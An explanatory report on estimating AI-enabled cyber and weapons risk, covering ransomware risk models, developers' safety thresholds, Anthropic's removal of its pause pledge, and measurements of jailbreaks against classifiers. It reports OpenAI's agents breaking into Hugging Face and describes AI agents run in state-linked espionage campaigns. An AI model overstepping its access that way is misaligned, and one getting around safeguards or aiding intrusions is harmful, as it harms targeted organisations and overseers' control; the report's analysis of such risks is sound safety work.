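Suppose an intruder has a 0.9 chance of getting into a network, 0.5 of gaining administrator access, 0.6 of reaching the right machine and 0.8 of copying the data. Multiplying these gives 0.216, so about one attempt in five succeeds. If AI raises the chance of gaining administrator access from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall chance rises to 0.346, or 1.6 times as high. If AI also allows three times as many attempts per year, the yearly number of successes is 4.8 times as high.

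### A ransomware baseline

The researchers published one baseline in full. It covers gangs of about ten people who use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal business and attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. It assumes that AI gives the gangs negligible help.

Nobody keeps a register of such gangs, so the researchers estimated their number by narrowing down a larger group. They assumed that the ransomware businesses had 700 partners, of which about 200 were ten-person gangs. They estimated that 40% of these gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and lock the victim's data, and that 29% of those get in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. This leaves about ten gangs.

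The number of attempts per year was harder to estimate. A gang has enough working time for about 150, but past cases suggested 350, and a gang that wanted one ransom a month would need about 400. The researchers chose 200, giving most weight to working time.

| Factor | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang in a year | 200 | 75–500 |
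| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Product of nine steps, each with its own range |
| Average ransom per success, counting victims who refuse to pay | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million |

These values imply 128 successful attacks and a little over $100 million in damage a year. As a check, the researchers scaled the gangs' income up to the whole ransomware trade and got about $600 million. The research company Chainalysis put ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million, which is the same order of magnitude. But this checks only the ransoms, and recovery costs make up four-fifths of the estimated damage.

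The estimate of 350 attempts depends heavily on the assumed success rate. The researchers divided about 35 successes a year by an assumed rate of 10%. The model's own rate of 6.4% would give nearly 550 attempts, which is above the top of their range.

### From test scores to attacks

To add AI to the model, the researchers used two benchmarks as measures of what an AI system can do. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and linked each factor in the risk model to one of the benchmarks.

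Nine cybersecurity experts then answered questions such as this: if an AI system can complete this task and every easier one, what is the chance that a gang using it gets into the company's network? For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Each expert had 50 questions to answer, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then answered again.

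Experts spent much of the discussion on how criminals would behave. AI could save a gang most of the time it spends on technical work, but some doubted that gangs would want to attack far more often and risk drawing attention. Others pointed out that a newcomer's main obstacle is being accepted by a ransomware business. Hacking tools don't remove the need to gain its trust. LockBit, for example, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

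Expert elicitation on this scale takes weeks or months, so the nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario involving small companies. To cover all nine scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in five roles, including malware analyst and network defence specialist. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random draws) carried the uncertainty through to the total, as in Righetti's model. Here, each run took all its values from one randomly chosen expert. This preserves links between that expert's estimates, since someone who expects many more gangs may also expect more attempts.

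For ransomware attacks on small companies with the AI of late 2025, the distribution of the simulated experts' totals peaked near $103 million a year, with a 90% range of about $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI system that could complete every benchmark task, the peak was near $196 million and the top of the range was $2.9 billion.

### What the model found

With the AI of late 2025, the average yearly loss was higher than in the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of the change in any of them.

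Later events suggest the simulated experts underestimated the number of attempts. In October 2026, the espionage group Vapor Panda used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, as many targets as the typical ransomware gang in SaferAI's model attempts in a year. Vapor Panda is state-linked rather than a ransomware gang, but the limits the simulated experts had in mind, such as infrastructure and the need for people to check the AI's work, apply to both kinds of group.

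There was no clear sign that AI would help ransomware gangs move up to larger companies. The number of gangs attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. More capable AI attracted more infrastructure saboteurs to large facilities than to small ones, but successful attacks rose less at the large facilities.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave lower totals than people did. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The formula multiplies three quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In some cases, people estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

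This doesn't show the human experts were right. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it. The simulated experts made a stranger mistake, sometimes lowering an estimate when the AI system could do a harder task in addition to all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### Why did AI seem to reduce the risk of espionage?

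The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, one involving ransomware against large companies and the other espionage. In the espionage scenario, a leading state's best cyber unit steals missile and aircraft designs from a large weapons contractor. All four factors in this scenario were lower with the AI of late 2025 than in the baseline.

Murray and colleagues think this had two causes. One is that the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the way and sometimes mislead their users. The experts accepted that such a skilled unit could avoid most of the trouble, so they made only small reductions. But the factors are multiplied together, so if all four fall by 10%, the total falls by 34%.

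The other cause has nothing to do with spies. Some of the baseline ranges were very lopsided, with a small chance of very high values. The simulated experts saw these ranges but often gave narrower, more symmetrical ones, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose average is:

Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

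A range from 2 to 78 with a most likely value of 10 has an average of 20. A range from 5 to 15 with the same most likely value has an average of 10. A simulated expert who thought AI would make no difference could therefore accidentally halve the average by giving a narrower range.

The scale of real espionage campaigns reported soon afterwards is hard to reconcile with an estimate that AI reduces the number of attempts. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign in November 2025, a month after SaferAI's latest simulations. Claude's false claims caused problems for the group, but it still used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. In 2026, Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 each used agents against hundreds of organisations. State-linked groups presumably use agents this way because they expect to gain from it.

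The campaigns don't refute the estimate by themselves, because the scenario describes an OC5 operation, the highest level on RAND's scale. The known campaigns relied heavily on public tools, and ARTEX in particular generated a lot of conspicuous activity. A unit that wants to stay hidden inside a weapons contractor for years might well lose more from an AI system's mistakes than it gains in speed.

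The timing also differs, because SaferAI's estimate concerns the AI of late 2025 and only one of these campaigns, GTG-1002, dates from that period. Nobody knows what any of the groups would have stolen without AI. The estimate is in dollars, and nobody has put a dollar value on what the groups took.

But the estimate was weak even before the campaigns came to light, because it relies on simulated experts and the narrower ranges could account for much of the fall. Developers should treat the effect of AI on OC5 espionage as unknown and ask human experts to estimate an OC4 scenario, which would be closer to the known campaigns.

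### When one success reaches thousands of victims

SaferAI's formula suits crimes in which each successful attack harms one organisation, but a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can harm thousands. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), GovAI modelled the risk that AI helps people build worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017.

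GovAI's researchers first concluded that the main bottleneck was developing "elite exploits", attack programs that work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on anything. They then divided the risk into the number of actors able to build such a worm, their willingness to do so and the damage it would cause. For evidence, they used historical cases and a small survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters.

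GovAI concluded that worms could plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop elite exploits. Survey respondents also considered a scenario in which this ability was widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. If the new total were $20 billion, for example, AI would account for $10 billion to $16 billion of it.

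GovAI's approach deals better with extreme losses because it involves asking about them directly. SaferAI's experts gave ranges for average values, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when estimating averages. Developers can also test GovAI's bottleneck by checking whether moderately skilled people can build an elite exploit with the AI system's help.

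Willingness to attack is much harder to test. A destructive worm may earn its creator little money and can spread to the creator's own country, so many people who could build one might never release it. GovAI stresses that its sample was small and its evidence fragmentary. The experts it surveyed also disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would best reduce the risk.

### Counting the attacker's costs

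Murray and colleagues' methodology paper summarises a method that Google DeepMind published in 2025, based on the resources attackers need. DeepMind's researchers drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks, then used the cyber kill chain to divide each attack into phases. With the help of experts, they identified bottlenecks, which they defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

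Suppose an attack costs $20,000, of which $1,000 is spent researching the target and $10,000 finding a usable flaw. An AI system that made the research free would save the attacker only 5%. A system that cut the cost of finding the flaw by 60% would bring the total down to $14,000. An attacker with $140,000 to spend could then afford ten attacks instead of seven.

Costs can also help predict how attackers will adapt. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, each attempt has a 6.4% chance of earning an average of $165,000, so a gang earns about $10,600 per attempt on average. If attacking a company costs $14,000 per attempt, the gang would expect to lose money. If AI lowers that cost to $9,000, the company becomes a target, even though past records would show no attacks on it.

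But a cheap step can still stop an attack. Storm-0940 could guess passwords cheaply, for example, but none of its recorded guesses worked. Under DeepMind's 10% rule, such a step might not count as a bottleneck. Savings also matter less to a rich intelligence service than to a small gang. Murray and colleagues prefer to focus on the likelihood of each step, partly because they think this works for more kinds of risk.

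### Where multiplication misleads

Multiplying probabilities can suggest that the steps are unrelated. SaferAI largely avoids this by asking experts to assume that the attacker has completed the previous step. But the model records only whether each step succeeded, so it treats an intruder who set off alarms the same as one who entered quietly, although the first is more likely to be caught later.

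When an attacker can try more than one method for the same step, the model assumes the methods succeed or fail independently. If each of two methods has a 50% chance, the model gives the step a 75% chance of success. But if the methods always succeed or fail together, for example because the same administrator has blocked both or neither, the true figure is 50%.

The number of attempts and the chance of success can also affect each other. In the four-step example, successes rose by a factor of 4.8 because the extra attempts were as likely to work as the original ones. If the extra attempts go to companies where the chance is only half as high, successes rise by a factor of 3.2.

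Multiplying a baseline doesn't work for attacks that nobody carries out yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of attempts is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero. An analyst would have to estimate the number of new attackers directly, which is harder.

### Benchmarks that don't fit the crime

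The largest estimated uplift was for amateur phishing, but neither benchmark tests how well an AI system can deceive people. To estimate the chance that a victim pays a ransom, the researchers used Cybench, partly because it includes encryption puzzles. Several of the human experts found it hard to say what such puzzles reveal about negotiation. Murray and colleagues list the lack of suitable benchmarks as a limitation.

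AI systems also don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to SaferAI came from an OpenAI agent that found five flaws. In SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The researchers treated this as equivalent to completing the 14 easiest tasks. The simulated experts therefore estimated the effect of an imaginary AI system that could do those 14 tasks and none of the harder ones.

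These scores are also old. OpenAI's Astra models, which took over AISI's hardest simulated network in 2026, are far more capable than the AI systems of 2025. SaferAI's estimates for AI that can complete every task are probably a better guide to the present.

### Defenders have AI too

SaferAI's estimates leave out any improvement in defence because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say the model could include it. In the four-step example, AI raised the attacker's chance of success from 0.216 to 0.346. Defenders could cancel this increase by cutting the attacker's chance of success at the third step from 0.6 to 0.375. If the number of attempts had also tripled, they would have to cut it to 0.125 to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same as before AI.

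Not every organisation will manage that. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that 87% of large companies but only 34% of medium-sized ones use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. If large companies adopt AI defences first, attackers may turn to smaller ones. Smaller companies might then suffer more successful attacks while the total number hardly changed.

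Analysts can compare cyber estimates with events sooner than they can for bioterrorism. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly records show no effect, analysts can review the model. Adaptation makes this comparison harder to interpret, because a year without a rise could mean either that AI gave attackers little help or that defenders used it equally well. The baseline will also become harder to update, since new records increasingly describe criminals who already use AI.

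## At what level of risk do stricter safeguards apply?

Developers need to know when ordinary safeguards stop being enough, so most set thresholds in advance, in public documents often called frontier safety frameworks. But nobody can estimate the risk of an attack precisely enough to justify releasing a model at a 0.9% risk and withholding it at 1.1%.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of threshold that developers apply in turn. The first, an enabling capability threshold, is the point at which a model could help cause extreme harm if the developer released it without extra safeguards. Once a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards and applies the second threshold, which determines whether the residual risk is low enough to release the model or keep training it. This "if-then" design lets a company plan for a danger that doesn't exist yet without adding safeguards before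 they are needed.

### What a threshold can measure

Developers and lawmakers can base a threshold on four things. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Easy to measure | More computing power doesn't always mean more danger |
| Capability | The model can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself | Developers can test for it before release | Tests may miss the abilities that matter most |
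| Outcome | The model would let a small gang shut down a hospital network | Tied directly to a real harm | Hard to define and test realistic scenarios |
| Risk | The model raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic above 1% | Measures the danger itself | The estimates are very uncertain |

Risk thresholds are hard to apply because risk estimates are so uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, so he couldn't say with confidence whether a model had crossed a 1% threshold. Capability thresholds are the most common type for cyber attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capabilities track danger better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk.

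A capability threshold still depends on a judgement that a model with that ability would make attacks too likely or too harmful. If the number of would-be attackers doubled, the risk would roughly double too, but the model would stay on the same side of the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends that developers first state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then use risk modelling to show that their thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that level.

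Computing power works better as a first filter. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using it to pick out models that need attention and then comparing those models with a reference model. EU and Californian law similarly use it to decide which models their rules cover, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively.

OpenAI proposed another measure in December 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants shared industry standards, under which developers would prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other tests. But a perplexity score doesn't show which attacks a model could help with. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the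 scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Six companies' thresholds

The table paraphrases the main thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and OpenAI's from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The other four companies' thresholds are those in force in January 2026.

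| Company | Weapons | Cyber attacks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. **CB-2:** replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | None | **CB-1:** filters, access controls and protection against theft of the model. **CB-2:** at least as strong, covering more uses |
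| OpenAI | **High:** gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. **Critical:** helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or does the whole job without people | **High:** automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. **Critical:** does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | **High:** safeguards before release. **Critical:** safeguards during development too |
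| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | A documented case that the safeguards are adequate, before general release |
| Meta | Puts known weapons within reach of people with low or moderate skill, or new biological ones within reach of experts | Automates a complete break-in at a well-protected company, exploits critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or enables fraud on a huge scale | No release at "high" risk and a halt to development at "critical" risk, unless safeguards lower it |
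| Microsoft | Gives significant help to someone developing and using a CBRN weapon | **High:** gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks. **Critical:** helps low-skilled people exploit major flaws, or experts attack hardened targets in new ways | Safeguards, and tests of whether they work, before release |
| Amazon | Enables a non-expert to reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon | Gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their use | No release without appropriate safeguards |

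Anthropic's cell is empty because its current policy has no threshold for cyber attacks, though it covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. This is a recent change. The Frontier Model Forum's list of January 2026 still included a cyber entry for Anthropic, taken from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

Anthropic restricts cyber misuse even though it has no threshold for it. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the settings for approved security testers, the model completed 34 of the 50. But without a threshold, outsiders can't tell which new ability would make Anthropic tighten its safeguards.

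Anthropic and OpenAI also have no thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons. The main barrier to building these weapons is material that an AI model can't supply, so this gap probably matters less than the cyber one.

Any comparison of this kind dates quickly. Anthropic alone put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

### Three rating decisions

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a terminal. It was the first product the company treated as High for biology and chemistry, a threshold that requires the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution because its own tests and those of outside biosecurity specialists hadn't ruled it out. The safeguards included training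 the agent to refuse dangerous requests, monitors that checked conversations about biology and could block answers, and a process for banning users.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit to novices from models of the same period, which is some evidence that OpenAI took the precaution earlier than necessary. But the results appeared seven months after the launch, so OpenAI couldn't have waited for them without delaying the product.

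In less than a month, OpenAI went from suspecting that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability to concluding that it had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company couldn't rule out the Critical level, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary. After further tests, it announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, because with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. AISI's later tests, in which Astra repeatedly took over a hardened network, are consistent with that rating, although nobody was defending the network.

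A Critical rating affects how a company both develops and sells a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure the company's research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and expand research on making models behave as intended. When Astra went on sale in September, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

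By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Every model also had to pass a safety review before it moved from research to use by employees, and another before it reached customers. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards in response to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so the rating doesn't explain all of these changes.

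In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the CB-1 threshold but not the next one, CB-2. CB-1 concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do using the best AI models of 2023.

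No benchmark measures whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, so a CB-2 rating depends heavily on expert judgement. Anthropic's earlier planning exercise with Mythos Preview gave fair evidence that the model couldn't yet replace such a specialist, but only ten biologists took part. Anthropic also revised its definition of CB-2 in May 2026, between the releases of Mythos Preview and Opus 5.5, so it judged the two models by different criteria.

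The CB-1 rating changed little in practice because it calls for protections that Anthropic had been using for its leading models since 2025. If Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2, Anthropic would have had to extend those protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and advise governments on how to detect them.

### Acting when nobody can be sure

The OpenAI cases follow a common rule that stricter safeguards apply once a developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. To avoid them, the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold.

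The argument for adding safeguards that may prove unnecessary is that leaving out necessary ones could do much more harm. In Righetti's model, the AI help he describes adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If there is a one in ten chance that a new AI model provides this help, and safeguards would prevent half of the harm, they would save an expected 600 lives a year. His conversion rate values those lives at about $5 billion, so safeguards that cost less than that a year would be worthwhile despite a nine in ten chance of being unnecessary. The benefit would be smaller if attackers could get the same help from another company's model.

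Precautionary safeguards interfere least with legitimate work when they cover a narrow subject that few customers ask about, such as dangerous pathogens. They interfere much more in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same skills as attackers. Between April and July 2026, organisations with special access to Anthropic's Mythos models used them to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems, according to Help Net Security. If Anthropic had withheld the models from everyone as a precaution, many of those flaws might still be undiscovered. Vetting users reduces this interference, but approval for security testing can take a few weeks, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept individual researchers for that level of access.

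Stricter safeguards also burden the developer. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and OpenAI says its new requirements slow down its releases.

The rule also becomes less informative as models improve. Once tests can no longer rule out an ability, every new model gets the stricter rating whether or not it has that ability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a version of this problem in February, writing that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A precautionary rating should therefore prompt the developer to look for better evidence, as it did with Astra. Otherwise, nobody will know whether the model is slightly over the threshold or far beyond it.

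### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic removed the promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026.

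Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a pause by one might only hand the lead to others. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. In the new policy, the company separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

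Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that could replace weapons specialists but not Anthropic's own researchers would trigger neither promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it.

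The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers the absolute risk left after safeguards. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models pose the same danger, its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

The removal was a step backwards by the standard that Stelling and colleagues had applied two months earlier. They argue that a framework should commit a developer to pausing until it has sufficient controls. They also warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI, for example, may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that OpenAI must confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and remain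 more cautious than the rival. Google says that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them too, and if every company took this position, none would have to act first.

Later events partly support each side. In 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, a decision the company said was unrelated to any safety incident. Companies can therefore withstand short pauses while others continue, which weakens Anthropic's argument. But a pause of several weeks sets a company back much less than an indefinite one, which the original pledge could have required. The companies also chose when to stop and when to resume, so these pauses are poor evidence that a company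 would stop when it badly wanted to continue.

### How much help is "significant"?

Many of the thresholds depend on words that nobody has defined. Anthropic refers to models that "significantly" help, OpenAI to "meaningful" help and Amazon to "material" help. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers have to judge for themselves what these words mean, and that this makes companies hard to compare. It also finds little agreement on what counts as good security practice, although several cyber thresholds depend on how well protected the target is.

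Suppose 5% of novices complete a laboratory project without AI and 11% complete it with AI. Many people would call that increase significant because the success rate more than doubled, but the model would not meet Righetti's standard of a rise of ten percentage points. Two honest companies could therefore get identical results from this trial and give opposite ratings.

The same problem affects the decision to release a model once it has safeguards. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company has to be, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

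Anthropic defends flexibility by arguing that nobody can yet say in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid and now prefers to require a strong argument for safety. Models have quickly outgrown their tests, which supports this position. But a company could still publish a numerical cutoff for each test and explain any later change. Anthropic did publish one for its virology trial, so readers could see that Mythos Preview fell short of it.

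### Thresholds for novices, attacks by professionals

Most cyber thresholds focus on whether AI lets unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though such groups may be able to do the most harm. Yet GTG-1002, Vapor Panda and Storm-0940, the groups behind the three main espionage campaigns reported so far, all had suspected links to a state.

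The reasons to put novices first are that skilled groups gain less from each piece of advice, that they are fewer in number, and that, as the Forum suggests, they may pay more attention to international norms. These reasons are strongest for biological weapons, where a large number of newly capable people could include one who wants to start an epidemic. They are much weaker for espionage, because states spy routinely and benefit from attacking more targets with the same staff.

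The known campaigns could also fall below the thresholds that don't mention the attacker's skill. Several of those thresholds require attacks without human intervention, but people directed all three campaigns. Others require well-protected targets, whereas Vapor Panda got into a Greek government body with login keys from 2022. A model could therefore help a state-linked group enter hundreds of poorly protected organisations without reaching the level at which some companies tighten their safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold comes closest to covering this, because it includes removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations.

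Most of the thresholds refer to destruction, economic damage or the difficulty of the break-in. Hardly any measure the ability to steal secrets and stay hidden, which are the aims of espionage. A threshold for espionage might specify how many organisations one experienced operator can attack at once, or how long an agent can stay in a monitored network before defenders notice it.

### How independent graders rate the frameworks

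In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

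The graders scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, the area that matters most for thresholds. The scores were low because the frameworks relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

These grades measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The graders also gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. The criteria come from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the graders, so SaferAI was partly marking companies against its own ideas. Anthropic's score of 34%, which predates the removal of its pledge to pause, doesn't mean that the company manages a third of its risk. The grades are more useful for comparing companies and finding gaps.

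### What the law requires

The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They must always assess CBRN and cyber risks, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Developers still decide what "acceptable" means, but must justify their decision to a regulator that can impose fines. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

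California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess models against them and apply safeguards. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require a company to pause. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

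A Californian developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law applies fully only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a court can more easily find a breach of a precise promise than of a vague one.

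Anthropic and OpenAI now describe how they comply with these laws in documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI says its main framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This separation lets a company weaken its voluntary promises without changing the document that regulators are most likely to enforce.

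## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and by how much?

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to choose safeguards, and each one acts on only some steps of an attack. For example, a filter for dangerous questions about biological viruses does not stop a spy from using an agent to sort stolen emails.

| Safeguard | How it works | Whom it stops best | Who may get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
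| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Casual and unskilled users | People skilled at manipulating models |
| Classifiers | Separate filters check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Novices who ask about a clearly dangerous subject | Experts with time to experiment, and anyone whose requests look like normal work |
| Limits on tools and permissions | The agent can't reach certain systems, or needs approval first | Outsiders who hijack an honest user's agent | Customers who connect the model to their own tools |
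| Identity checks and vetted access | Only approved users get the riskiest abilities | Anonymous criminals and novices | Dishonest insiders and people with false or stolen credentials |
| Account monitoring and bans | The developer looks for suspicious patterns over time | Repeat offenders and large automated campaigns | Patient attackers with several accounts |
| Protection of model weights | Few people and machines can reach the model's files | Most criminals and less capable spies | The most capable states |
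| Screening of DNA orders | Sellers check the customer and the genetic sequence | People who have to buy dangerous genetic material | People who find a seller that doesn't check |
| Faster patching | Software makers fix flaws before attackers use them | Attackers who rely on known flaws | Attackers with stolen passwords |

The AI developer controls the first six safeguards. Screening and patching work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

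Refusal training is the most basic safeguard, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it changes a model's surface behaviour while leaving the underlying ability in place, so further training on harmful examples can undo it. Removing the ability would be more robust, but methods for this are still largely experimental. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of training can prevent a model from learning dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how precisely this works in practice.

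### How well do filters work?

The most detailed public measurements are of Anthropic's classifiers for CBRN weapons content. Testers try to beat them with jailbreaks, prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which works on most dangerous questions in a subject, is the most worrying kind because an attacker usually needs help with more than one step.

Anthropic found that its first classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19.

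*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic design, which needs less computation. A probe, a simple statistical test on numbers the model already computes, checks every exchange. If it flags one, a stronger classifier checks the request and answer together. The researchers ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed.

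The researchers also paid outsiders to attack this system and three others. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
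| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

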